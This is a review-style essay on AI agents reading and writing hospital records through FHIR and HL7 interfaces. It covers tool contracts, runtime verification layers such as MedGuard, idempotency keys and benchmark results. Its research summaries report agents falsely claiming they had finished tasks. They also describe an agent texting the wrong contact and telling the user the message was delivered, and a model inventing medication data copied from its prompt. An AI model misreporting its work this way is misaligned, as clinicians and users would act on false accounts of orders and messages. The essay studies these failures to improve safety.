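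Experts do not always agree on what a rule requires, either. In *Where are we on my isMod tracker* (2018), FHIR contributors McKenzie and Moehrke argue over whether a receiver must understand a modifier element. McKenzie objects to the phrase "must understand" because a program may ignore a modifier that makes no difference to its task. Moehrke asks how a program could know that without understanding the element. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* describes rejection as "typically the only safe action" when a receiver encounters an unexpected modifier, unless the receiver can establish that processing is safe.

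Adoption is also slow. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey Highlights FHIR Momentum, Ongoing Implementation Challenges* (2025) describes a 2025 survey of 82 people in 52 countries. The survey found that most of the countries used FHIR, but only a minority used it as their main national standard, and several versions were in circulation. Health Data Management reports that in the 2026 edition, 62% of 101 respondents said FHIR was in active use in their country, 20% called it the primary standard and 75% named lack of knowledge as a problem. Both surveys drew on people who already work on interoperability, so general familiarity is probably lower.

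Even a good mapping becomes outdated as code lists change, suppliers release new versions, and the people who understood a local field leave. Kramer and Weistra concede that many hospitals have fields whose original developers are gone, and that nobody knows how staff use them now. This is probably the most serious difficulty for their position, because a standard records an agreement about meaning, and nobody is able to make one for these fields.

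Supporters of fixing meaning in advance have a fair answer to much of this. Local variation does less damage once somebody documents it, and the PKB and OnBase rules show that suppliers can document it precisely. A tool author who reads those rules can build an adapter that sends the right marks to each product. Models can help with the reading, and Vreeman reports that HL7 now publishes experimental versions of its specifications in a compact text format that suits them. Regulation may also narrow the choices. According to evestel's summary, the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, is expected to require common interfaces across health software by 2030.

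When nobody knows what an old field means, a model has no definition to work from either. It might infer the meaning from thousands of past entries, which would be a useful start for a human investigation. Supporters of fixed meaning would have the tool refuse the field until somebody confirms the meaning. Staff must then enter the data by hand, and they will make mistakes of their own. Neither HL7's rules nor Pan and Hou's experiment shows how often this would happen in a hospital.

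A contract that decays needs maintenance more than it needs a different method. A mapping table can name the release of the code list its reviewers used, and a tool can refuse codes added later until somebody reviews them. Staff can repeat the end-to-end tests whenever either system changes. Even a perfectly maintained contract can miss an error, though. If the physician asks for 40 mEq and the agent sends 80 mEq, the unit, the drug code and the operation are all correct, and no rule written in advance contains the physician's instruction.

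## The case for checking every read and write while the agent runs

Even when a tool contract is correct, an order can go missing, arrive twice or end up in another patient's record. A rule written in advance can't show what happened to a particular order, and the agent's only information is the tool's reply. Some researchers therefore want software between the agent and the record to check each exchange as it happens. Before the agent uses a reply, this software checks that the data are current and belong to the right patient. After a write, it reads the record again to see what the older system stored. Pan and Hou put a similar read-back inside the tool, but a separate layer can also protect tools built without one.

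Supporters don't expect models to make these checks unprompted. In *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, six models copied diagnosis codes from emergency visits into patient records and could answer "UNKNOWN" if in doubt. The researchers tampered with one visit in each batch of ten. When they swapped in another patient's entire header, GPT-4.1 flagged the visit in 17.4% of runs. When they changed one digit of the record number, it never flagged the visit. Newer models may catch more of these errors, but a program that compares the two record numbers catches them every time.

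An agent's own report is weak evidence too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the software they had used. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents that explicitly signalled completion falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

Fixed checks can prevent errors without making an agent less useful. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes a rule that blocked every write until the agent had completed a verification step. The rule reduced the share of writes that came too early from 4.3% to zero out of 467, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before (49% against 46%). *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small checks on a tool's arguments and the database can increase the number of completed tasks, because they stop silent errors that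 the agent could not have repaired later.

### MedAgentBench and orders that nobody placed

Testing such checks on health records requires a test record that agents can change. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark on which much of this research builds, did not originally provide one. It has 300 tasks of ten types, set in a simulated EHR with a FHIR interface and the records of about 100 patients. Some tasks ask for a fact, such as a patient's age or latest blood sugar. Five of the ten types can require a write, such as an order that depends on a laboratory value.

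The agent reads with GET requests and creates records with POST requests, but the benchmark forwards only the GET requests to the server. When the agent sends a POST, the benchmark checks that the content is valid JSON and replies that the order succeeded. A grader later inspects the proposed order. Jiang and colleagues chose this design partly because the simulated EHR takes about 90 seconds to start. Their protocol can show that an agent wrote a suitable order, but not that the record ended up correct.

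In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent the same order to two addresses on the benchmark's own server. The server created the order at its address for service requests but rejected it with an error at its general address. An agent in the benchmark receives the same confirmation in both cases, so it has no reason to correct the address.

The team also ran 50 tasks five times each with identical inputs. In the least stable setting, a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one order on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 28 of them, the differences included a code, a recorded value or a dose. Stronger models may vary much less, but the result supports checking each order as the agent places it.

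The scoring also rewarded doing nothing. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that ended every task immediately without calling a tool. It passed 41.7% of 600 tasks from the original benchmark and its extension, because many of the patients needed no treatment. On the team's corrected set of 508 tasks, the same agent passes 8.9% and GPT-5.5, the best model tested, passes 78.7%. The corrected version still grades the proposed order, whereas some newer benchmarks, including *PhysicianBench* (2026), carry out the agent's actions and inspect the resulting record.

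### Six faults and MedGuard's response to each

In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) carried out the writes in the MedAgentBench tasks and then deliberately disturbed the connection. This is fault injection, which introduces known errors and measures whether a system catches or survives them. MedToolFault is the benchmark, and MedGuard is a software layer between the agent and its tools. The main test combined 255 tasks, 60 of which required a write, with the faults that could affect them.

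| Fault | What the test does | MedGuard's response | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | Rejects a search by `patient`, although the server's documentation gives the name as `subject` | Looks up the documented name and corrects the request | 152 |
| Transient failure | Returns a temporary server error | Repeats the read a limited number of times | 255 |
| Stale or incomplete evidence | Returns an outdated result | Reads the authoritative record and follows every page of results | 71 |
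| Patient mismatch | Returns other patients' results | Checks the patient named in each result and reads again | 104 |
| Provenance conflict | Returns a preliminary result that conflicts with the final one | Checks source and status, and keeps only final or corrected results | 104 |
| Ambiguous write | Times out after a write, which the server has stored in half the tests | Compares the record before and after the write | 120 |

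An agent achieves "safe success" only if its answer is correct, the record contains the required change, and the record contains no forbidden change, such as a duplicate or an entry for the wrong patient. A separate program checks this after the agent finishes. MedGuard has no access to the expected answers and uses only tools that an unguarded agent also has.

### An order that times out

Suppose the agent orders 40 mEq of potassium chloride, this time with the correct unit, and the connection times out. If the pharmacy system stored the order before the connection failed, a second attempt would give the patient two orders, totaling 80 mEq. If the order was not stored, the patient's low potassium goes untreated unless the agent tries again. The error message is identical in both cases, so even a very capable model can't tell from it whether the order was stored.

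MedGuard handles the write in four steps:

1. It looks up equivalent orders already in the patient's record and notes which ones exist.
2. It sends the new order.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, it looks up equivalent orders again and compares the two lists.
4. If there is exactly one new order, it treats the write as complete. If there is none, it sends the order once more. If there are several, or the lookup fails, it leaves the outcome unestablished.

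The first step is easy to overlook. A patient may already have an identical order from the morning, and software that looked only after the timeout could mistake it for the new one. If A is the morning's order, the comparison can turn out as follows:

| What actually happened | Orders found after the timeout | MedGuard's action | New orders in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stored the order, but the reply was lost | A and B | Accepts B | One |
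| The system never stored the order | A | Sends it again | One |
| The system stored the order but doesn't show it yet | A | Sends it again | Two |
| The order was lost, and a colleague placed an identical one | A and B | Accepts B as the agent's own | One, from the colleague |

When the server had stored the write but the reply was lost, MedGuard produced no duplicates in 60 tests for any of the nine model configurations. For Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, simply retrying created 51 duplicates in those 60 tests, while the model acting on its own created 5. When the server had not stored the write, none of the three approaches created a duplicate.

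Creating no duplicate orders doesn't prove that an agent is good, because an agent that never manages to place an order can't duplicate it. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini performed poorly overall, yet created no duplicates with or without MedGuard.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a similar wrapper on two office tasks. After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper checks whether the intended change is present and retries only if the check returns "no", rather than "yes" or "unknown". One task included sending a customer a single welcome message. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates on that task fell from 72% to 20%, and success rose from 64% to 100%. The success measure evidently did not count every duplicate as a failure. In a separate comparison, software that checked but never retried did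 about as well as software that did both. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the check, while each retry carries some risk.

### When the record cannot answer yet

The third case in the table is the most troublesome for this approach. If an HL7 version 2 receiver has queued an order but not yet processed it, a read-back may find nothing. Zhan and colleagues simulated such a delay by hiding a stored write from MedGuard's next read. All four models they tested with MedGuard failed all 60 tests. Under its own rules, MedGuard should resend the order when it finds no new record, which is the wrong response here.

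A better checking procedure would not remove the problem. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proved this for any procedure that relies only on reading and waiting, as long as nobody knows the maximum delay. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within ten minutes when its first order has been lost. It must send a second order within that time. If the first order is instead delayed and takes effect after eleven minutes, the record until then looks the same as if the order had been lost, so the agent again sends a second one and the patient ends up with two.

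If the maximum delay is known and short, the agent can wait that long and then check. Li tested longer delays, from 40 seconds to two hours. In 84% of episodes, a policy of waiting up to an hour completed the work exactly once. The policy took 50 simulated minutes on average, which would be too slow for an urgent potassium order.

Li's tests used simulated payment, email and similar services, not health records, but they included the strongest models of September 2026. When the service had carried out a write but the reply was lost, six frontier models duplicated the write in only 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked for it before retrying. When the first request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. Duplicates occurred in 74% of episodes when the network itself delivered a request twice, and the agent saw no error. Across all the models in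 the main experiment, the agent reported that the task was complete in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

Agents duplicated a smaller share of writes when they had no way to check than when their check couldn't see the write: 13% of writes they could not read back, against 28% to 31% of non-repeatable writes they could. The frontier models relied on a read-back when they had one, and otherwise usually asked the simulated human operator, who knew the truth. A safety layer can also encourage a model to rely on a check instead of asking. When GPT-6 Sol was told that Li's guard would verify before any identical retry, it asked the operator less often, and its duplicates in the delayed cases rose from 50% to 71%.

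The most effective remedy was an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request and repeats with every retry. The receiving system carries out at most one request per key, so a late original and its retry take effect only once. When Li let every service accept keys, agents used them in 98% of episodes with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining duplicates arose because the agent had sent its first attempt without a key.

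The receiving system has to support keys, though, and an older pharmacy system may not. A tool server in front of it could recognize the agent's repeated requests and discard them. But if the tool server's own message to the pharmacy system times out, it can't determine whether the order went through, which is the same problem the agent had. On this point, the case for runtime checks depends on the case for better contracts, because somebody has to establish whether the older system recognizes repeated orders and how long it may take to process one.

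The label on a key can also mislead a model. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and, in some prompts, a second key that did not apply. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key an "Alternative key string", but only 10 times when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 made the right choice every time. Nurses in Columbus made a similar error with the "complete" button.

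### What MedGuard gained and where it made things worse

Without MedGuard, agents in nine configurations of eight models failed 32.2% to 67.8% of fault tests on tasks they could solve without faults. MedGuard raised safe success on those tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Qwen3-8B with reasoning gained the most, and its success across all fault tests rose from 44.8% to 88.6%, close to its score without faults.

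The results look less uniform when they include forbidden changes to the record, which Zhan and colleagues call unsafe states. The last two columns below count unsafe states in the 202 fault tests per model that required an action.

| Model | Success without faults | Success with faults, unguarded | Success with faults, MedGuard | Unsafe states, unguarded | Unsafe states, MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
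| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |

With MedGuard, Llama and Phi succeeded more often but also had more unsafe states, which are breaches of the benchmark's rules for the record. A likely explanation is that these weak models often write the wrong thing, and MedGuard helps more of their writes go through. But weakness can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B with reasoning, the strongest model in the test, also had more unsafe states with MedGuard. No clinician judged how many of these states would have harmed a patient.

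A simpler alternative is to put a checklist in the prompt. Zhan and colleagues tried this with four models, telling them to verify the patient's identity, the evidence and the outcome of each write. MedGuard still scored 14 to 19 points higher than the checklist for three of the models, with no clear difference for Llama. Removing parts of MedGuard showed that the checks on reads and the comparison of records each contributed to the gain for the same three models. On 100 read-only questions from a different benchmark, however, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist for any of the four.

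Checking software can also withhold information that the agent needs. In 732 fault tests with patient data from another source, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 481 times on its own but only 297 times with MedGuard. MedGuard replaced the server's error messages, which described what was wrong with a search, with a general notice that verification had failed. The model then repeated the same invalid search and never placed the order. Its unsafe states fell from 12 to zero, but reporting only that drop would hide the missing orders. On the same tests, GPT-OSS-20B's successes rose from 519 to 726 with MedGuard.

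The way the benchmark places its faults may somewhat overstate MedGuard's benefit. MedGuard makes extra reads before the agent's own request, and a one-time server error can hit one of those reads instead of the request. When the team made sure the error hit the agent's request, MedGuard lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 2.75 points.

MedGuard's comparison of records also assumes that nobody else is writing to the patient's record, which is seldom safe to assume in a hospital. When a second program added an equivalent entry during the test, MedGuard raised GPT-OSS-20B's successes from 3 to 60 out of 120 tests, but half still failed.

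These tests used only small open-weight models, none larger than about 20 billion parameters. Li's results suggest that stronger models would gain less. A comparable guard raised the share of tasks that a weak model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, completed exactly once from 59% to 76%. It left Claude Opus 5.5 at 77%, because that model already checked before retrying. A hospital using a frontier model might therefore gain little from a wrapper that only repeats the model's own checks. It would still benefit from checks that the model often omits and from a log of what the older system stored.

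### Faults of delivery and faults of meaning

Most of this evidence concerns delivery, meaning whether a message arrived, whether it arrived only once, and whether the sender can find out. A semantic mismatch can occur even when delivery is perfect. Temporary errors and ambiguous writes, which make up 375 of MedToolFault's 806 fault tests, are purely delivery faults. Interface drift involves a mismatched name, but it isn't silent because the server reports it as an error.

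The remaining 279 tests are closer to a mismatch of meaning. The agent receives a valid reply that is outdated, concerns another patient or contains a preliminary result, and could easily mistake it for the answer. MedGuard can catch these replies because FHIR has explicit fields for the patient, the date and the status of a result. Checking those fields would not have caught VA's wrong drug identifiers, because each record belonged to the right patient and had a valid number.

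None of the six faults changes the unit or code in an order the agent sends. MedGuard compares records only after an ambiguous reply, so it would not have rechecked the original potassium order, which the pharmacy system accepted as 40 mg. Reading back every write would not by itself catch the error. The invoice check used by Mansoor and colleagues compares the stored amount with the amount in the agent's call. For the potassium order, it would find 40 in both places and pass. To catch the error, the check would also need the physician's instruction and a rule or second model able to compare it with the stored order.

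## Do agents read and write older systems correctly?

A program that compares a physician's instruction with the stored order must first find that order and read it correctly. Supporters of letting the model translate expect it to do this even in a record full of local conventions, by inferring each field's meaning from the surrounding data. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 measured how often models succeed.

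Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *FHIR-AgentBench*, gave agents 2,931 questions about individual patients. The questions came from a collection gathered from healthcare professionals, and the answers from real, de-identified hospital records in FHIR format. An average patient had about 9,000 FHIR records. Together these came to some 3 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, which was too much to put in a prompt. The agents therefore had to search. The team compared five ways of working, shown here with the results for OpenAI's o4-mini:

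| How the agent worked | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Wrote its own FHIR search, one round | 25% |
| Fetched all records of one type, one round | 22% |
| Fetched all records of one type and analysed them with code, one round | 33% |
| Fetched records over several rounds | 20% |
| Fetched records over several rounds and analysed them with code | 50% |

Three other models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B) scored 44% to 47% with the best of these designs. An AI grader marked the answers, and people agreed with 97% of the 500 decisions they checked.

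o4-mini scored worst when it worked over several rounds without code, even though it found 71% of the relevant records that way, so finding the data was evidently not enough. FHIR records are nested and refer to one another, and the model handled them much better when it wrote a short program to go through them than when it read them directly.

### Valid searches that found nothing

Lee and colleagues print several of the failures in full. In three of them the agent sent a valid request, got a valid reply and drew the wrong conclusion:

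| Question | Where the agent looked | Where the data were | Agent's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many times did the patient have ostomy output since December 3? | Procedure records | Observation records | 0 | 68 |
| When was the breathing rate first below 23 today? | Observations with the LOINC code 9279-1 | Observations with the local code 220210 | No result | 2 a.m. |
| How often did the patient get a prescription for famotidine, a stomach drug, in the last hospital stay? | The drug name inside each prescription | A separate drug record that the prescription links to | 0 | 1 |

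None of these searches returned an error, and an empty result isn't suspicious in itself, since about 24% of the benchmark's questions have an empty answer. A physician who asked whether the patient was already on famotidine would have been wrongly told "no", as confidently as if it were correct.

The breathing-rate case is the most instructive for the claim that models can supply missing meaning. The model used 9279-1, which is the LOINC code for respiratory rate, but this hospital's data used its own code. Medical training would not have revealed that, but looking at a single breathing-rate record would have. With laboratory results, agents made roughly the opposite mistake and filtered on the test's readable name instead of its code. Names also vary within the raw data, which lists the same sedative as "Lorazepam" and "LORazepam", so a program that looks for one spelling misses the other.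 No general rule such as "always use the code" would have been right in all these cases, and the agent had to check what this particular system did.

Medication questions were especially hard because the drug's name was often in a separate record that the prescription linked to. With only one round of retrieval, o4-mini answered at most 10% of these questions correctly.

### Narrow tools in a Tokyo hospital

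Agents did far better with tools that people had written for specific clinical questions. Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-MCP*, connected GPT-4.1 to patient data at Keio University Hospital through the Model Context Protocol. Of the five tools they wrote, four ran fixed database queries, such as one for a patient's laboratory results between two dates, and the fifth calculated creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function that guides dosing. The test covered eight past patients who had received the antibiotic vancomycin for a bloodstream infection. The model attempted six tasks, ten times each, and the team compared its answers with those physicians had extracted by hand.

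GPT-4.1 always picked the right tool. It was correct every time on body weight, the species of bacteria found and current antibiotics. It retrieved the right white blood cell count in all ten runs for seven patients, but in only five of ten for the eighth. The hardest task was counting the days on vancomycin after blood cultures had turned negative, which GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten runs for some patients.

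Most errors occurred because the model chose a poor date range or misread a long reply. Some ranges were so wide that the reply exceeded the tool's record limit, and others were so narrow that they left out the relevant result. When it misread replies, it made mistakes such as listing a culture from another part of the body as a blood culture. The tool left both the choice of range and the reading of replies to the model. A tool that returned only the latest white cell count before a given date would have removed the need to choose a range.

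The most worrying failure occurred in a run where the antibiotic data were unavailable. The model reported that the patient was receiving "CTRX" (ceftriaxone) and "VCM" (vancomycin), both of which it had copied from the example in its prompt. Every patient in the study had received vancomycin at some point, so a physician could easily have believed the report.

Eight patients are too few to estimate an error rate, and questions about one kind of infection are easier than the full range of questions in FHIR-AgentBench. Even so, the difference between near-perfect scores and 50% is too large to attribute to the model alone. The people who wrote the Keio tools had already chosen the tables and codes, so GPT-4.1 didn't have to. Bellibatlu and colleagues mention a similar case in which GPT-4.1, given ready-made tools, worked examples and a memory, reached 91% on a revised version of MedAgentBench.

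Ready-made tools can also hide details such as how often their data is updated. The Keio tools read a copy of the hospital's data that the system refreshed every 24 hours. The delay made no difference to a study of old cases, but an agent that asked for this morning's potassium result could receive yesterday's and would have to notice the date on it.

### Longer tasks and newer models

All the models in those two studies date from 2025 or earlier. *PhysicianBench*, from May 2026, tested 12 newer models on much longer tasks. The 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care physician asked a specialist for advice, and each takes 27 tool calls on average. The agent has to gather the patient's data, reach a clinical judgment, place the orders and write the note. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 19%.

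A task counts only if the agent passes every checkpoint in it, so these scores understate how often agents pass individual checkpoints. With an average of 6.7 checkpoints per task, an agent that passed each one 89% of the time would complete about 46% of tasks, if one failure didn't make another more likely. For a hospital, though, the task completion rate is the relevant figure, because a correct diagnosis doesn't treat the patient if the order is missing.

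Finding data was no longer the main difficulty. Retrieval accounted for only 10% of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints, compared with 43% for clinical reasoning, 28% for documentation and 19% for carrying out actions. Part of the improvement may come from the test's use of standard terminologies, such as LOINC for laboratory results and vital signs. An agent that searches by the standard code will usually find the data, and it would not have encountered the local code that made the search for breathing rates fail.

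The failed actions bear more directly on mismatch. In most of them, the agent described the right order in its note but never created it in the record. A colleague who read the note would think the drug was on its way, but the pharmacy had received nothing. Physicians who typed "stop the 3 mg" into a notes field made much the same mistake by putting an instruction where the receiving software could not act on it.

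A comparison of the two leading models suggests that some errors come from checking too little of the record. Claude Opus 4.6 said one patient was not taking a certain type of stomach drug, although the record listed pantoprazole, a drug of that type. GPT-5.5 made more tool calls (42 per task, against 25) and stayed closer to the record. Yet the two models reached outright wrong clinical conclusions about equally often.

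Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, looked at how physicians phrase their requests. They built 324 conversations of four requests each from real hospital records and tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The average scores in English differed widely by type of request:

| Type of request | Average score |
|---|---|
| Look up one fact | 82.6% |
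| Write to the record | 76.1% |
| Reason about the findings | 54.9% |
| Gather data from several sources | 47.5% |

Physicians often leave out words that the context supplies. After a discussion of several laboratory tests, "and the potassium?" could mean "check it" or "order some". Scores on requests to write to the record averaged 55.6% when the request had no verb, compared with 87% to 91% when it was indirect in other ways. The missing verb probably explains only part of this gap, because the two groups contained different requests. When Du and colleagues reworded verbless requests to make them explicit and changed nothing else, scores rose by only 2.2 points on average. That average covers all types of request, so the effect on writes alone may be larger.

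The scores for writing also need some caution because an AI judge graded the agent's reply to the physician and did not score the tool calls separately. The notes in PhysicianBench show that a good reply about an order is weaker evidence than the order itself.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in Chinese than in English on the same cases. In 23% of the requests it passed only in Chinese, it skipped record searches in English that it had made correctly in Chinese. Du and colleagues suspect this is because English training text contains more warnings that AI systems cannot access medical records.

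### Tools with irregular rules

Older systems rarely behave as neatly as a benchmark's tools. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and several universities, measured how models perform when tools are deliberately made awkward. Its test system has 86 functions typical of a voice assistant, such as controlling lamps, tracking parcels and sending messages. The researchers added eight kinds of difficulty, including odd format rules, functions with confusingly similar names, advertisements mixed into results, and errors with hints about a workaround. Ten models then worked through 300 conversations.

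The advertisements reduced accuracy the most, cutting the average share of correct calls from 59.8% to 47.0%. The paper reports this as a 27.3% drop, which seems to be calculated relative to the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 21%. In one conversation, the agent showed a user a list of recipes and correctly left out the sponsored ones. When the user asked for the fifth and seventh, the agent opened two sponsored recipes because it had lost track of the filtered list's numbering.

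The models also broke rules stated explicitly in their instructions. One rule required the agent to check that a device was on before setting its colour, and to turn it on if it was off. Claude 4 Sonnet correctly handled 68% of the conversations with this requirement, and GPT-OSS-120B handled 90%. Another rule required a parcel number in the form "UPS-16", but agents sent "16". The two models failed on different format rules, so a hospital could not assume that a tool that works with one model will work with its successor.

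This suggests that better descriptions may not be enough to fix the problem, because the agent's prompt already stated the rule about the lamp in plain language. A tool that turned the lamp on automatically, or refused to set the colour of a lamp that was off, would not have depended on the model's recall of the rule.

One of the eight difficulties is a smaller version of the potassium problem. A function sets a temperature, but its description omits the unit. The paper lists the desirable response as "infer sensible default". That is reasonable for a thermostat, because 25 in a living room almost certainly means Celsius and the user will notice if the guess is wrong. Guessing the unit of a drug dose is dangerous, and an agent trained to do well on such tests would learn to guess when it ought to ask.

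The researchers also describe what agents did when a request failed. A user said, "Text the last person who messaged me." The message history returned an error, with a hint that only recent messages were available. The agent should have requested fewer messages. Instead, it opened the contact list, picked the first name, John Hill, sent him a greeting and told the user it had delivered the message. In another case, a database failure kept the agent from seeing the user's list of devices, and it tried to play a video on devices 4, 3 and 2 in turn.

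The paper says agents "occasionally" distort requests in this way, and the strongest model tested was a 2025 version of Claude 4 Sonnet. But the example is a semantic mismatch that begins inside the agent. Every call was valid, the message service sent the message as instructed, and the only false statement was the agent's report to the user. Comparing the sent message with the agent's call would have shown a match, because only the user's original words showed that John Hill was the wrong person.

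### The same order, five times

An agent that always chooses the wrong code is at least predictable. The repeated tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues covered two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and two settings of "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. The table shows how many of the 50 tasks, each run five times, fell into each group.

| | Qwen, low temperature | Qwen, higher | Llama, low temperature | Llama, higher |
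|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one run placed an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs placed an order, others did not | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| The code, recorded value or dose differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Among tasks with an order, the benchmark's pass or fail verdict differed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

A low temperature clearly helps, but even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical orders. When the researchers sent one request at a time to their own computer, a temperature of zero gave the same text every time. When other requests were running alongside, as would normally happen on a hospital's server, 4 of 12 test settings produced more than one answer in 20 attempts.

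When Llama left out an order, it usually still declared that it had finished. It did so in 61 of the 72 runs with a missing order, counted across the 26 tasks where it sometimes left the order out. The benchmark's score also hid much of the variation. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, the orders differed but the verdict stayed the same, and that verdict was nearly always "fail". An engineer who looked only at the scores would mistake several different faults for a single stable one.

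In this study, weak agents failed in inconsistent ways. It doesn't show capable agents succeeding inconsistently, because the agent's orders never varied on tasks that passed all five runs. PhysicianBench provides some evidence about a much stronger model, GPT-5.5, which solved about 57% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 28% in all three. Success therefore depended on the run for roughly three tasks in ten. A hospital that tested one of these tasks only once before going live could have seen it succeed by luck.

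### Mapping fields and choosing codes

If a model writes the mapping between two systems only once, variation between runs matters less, and the main concern is how many fields it maps correctly. *Large Language Models for Automating Structured Clinical Data Standardization* (Riquelme Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez Costa, 2025) tested two models on matching the columns of clinical data tables to FHIR. In a simulation of real conditions, GPT-4o scored between 68% and 70%, and a large Llama model between 54% and 58%. Incomplete descriptions of the source data were one of the main obstacles, and the models sometimes invented matches.

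If 69% of columns are mapped correctly, a reviewer of a 200-column database would have to find and correct about 62 mappings. That may still take less time than mapping all 200 by hand, provided the reviewer checks every column and not just those that look odd. The mappings would be a poor basis for converting data without review.

These figures are for tables, and HL7 version 2 messages could be easier or harder for a model. The standard defines a position and name for each field in a message, which gives a model more information than a column heading does. But it doesn't describe the segments and code tables that hospitals add themselves, so the model would face the same lack of descriptions there.

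Agents also used wrong codes in tests. Llama's orders differed in content between runs in 28 tasks. The codes differed in 23 of these, the recorded values in 18 and the doses in 3, with some overlap. Neither that experiment nor FHIR-AgentBench was designed to measure how accurately models assign codes, so they show that the error occurs but not how often.

Not every difference is an error. In two runs an agent sent the same SNOMED CT code, once with the label "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and once with "Orthopedic surgery referral". Software that reads the code would treat the two orders as the same. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted such labels as content, the number of Llama's tasks with differences at the low temperature rose from 0 to 10 of 21. A safety check that compares text would raise many such false alarms, but it would need the text to catch a prescription whose code and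 description are for different strengths.

### When the model sent the right call

It can be hard to tell which part of the system caused a mismatch. Zhou and colleagues attribute API semantic mismatches to the tool, which may interpret a request too broadly, fulfil it in an unexpected way or ignore a constraint. Yet in one of their examples the model was at fault, because it used a function for absolute values where it needed the length of a vector. They also list the search that returned papers from the wrong year twice, attributing the error once to a misread date filter and once to the way the query was written out before it reached the search engine.

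In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this last possibility in coding agents, which do much of their work by sending commands to a shell, the program that runs typed instructions. A command passes through up to five steps, each of which can alter it. For example, an agent writes `console.log("test")` to print the word "test". If one step strips the quotation marks, the program receives `console.log(test)`, an instruction to print the value of something named test. The researchers use the term intent-execution correspondence for the property lost here, which is that the program carries out the action the agent's call describes under the tool contract.

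Researchers examined 47,828 shell calls that six developers' agents had made on Windows during ordinary work. About a quarter of these, 11,982, were vulnerable because they contained code, special characters or long text that a processing step might alter. Of the vulnerable calls, 1,199 did change, which is 10.0% of them and 2.5% of all calls. In Claude Code's Bash tool, one of the most common routes, 12.0% of vulnerable calls changed. The usual change there merged pairs of backslashes, and 80.7% of the altered commands that ran did the wrong thing without reporting an error.

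Whether text arrives intact depends heavily on the route it takes. On Linux, all of the roughly 167,000 commands passed directly to the shell as a single argument arrived intact. The researchers also tested 22 MCP servers, and 10 of them altered at least some of the text they received. One changed backslashes in web addresses to forward slashes.

Agents coped badly with these changes because the error messages, when there were any, referred to the agent's own text. In one experiment, 13 models each had to save work with a message that contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but only 1 of 39 runs saved the right message. In 19 runs, the agent reported success even though the right message had not been saved.

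### Who gets the blame

The paper's most quoted figure is that a standard method of analysis, in which an AI judge reads the log of each failure, attributed 95.1% of production failures to the model. That is 97 failures in a small sample of 102. Two people labelled the causes of the same failures and found that the path was responsible for 56. The researchers chose the sample to include each type of cause, so 56 in 102 isn't the rate in daily use. A better figure for that rate comes from the 426 calls that failed with a syntax error in Bash or Python. The path caused 306 of them (72%), and the model wrote faulty text in 84.

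The judge was an older open model, Qwen2.5-72B, and a newer one might attribute fault to the agent less often. It would still be working from the same log, which records the call and the result but not what the program received in between. When prompted in two other ways, the same judge attributed fault to the path more often and did barely better than chance.

The researchers' own method looks at what arrived:

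1. A stand-in takes the place of the program that would have run the command. It reports the text it received and executes nothing.
2. The receiving program's own rules decide whether the change matters, since two different texts can mean the same thing.
3. The method repeats this for each step and identifies the first one that altered the action.
4. A repair tool, INTACT, then sends the command by a route that this step does not interpret, for instance in a file.
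5. If no such route exists, INTACT refuses the call and tells the agent what it did not run.

The researchers built a benchmark from the changes they had observed and replayed 173 failed tasks that involved an altered call. With INTACT in place and the agent's actions unchanged, 137 of them (79.2%) succeeded. None of 187 failures without an altered call did, which is good evidence that the repair acts only on the path. In daily use, INTACT rerouted all 227 calls that would otherwise have changed, adding about 4 milliseconds per call. Simply showing the model what had happened to its command made no significant difference.

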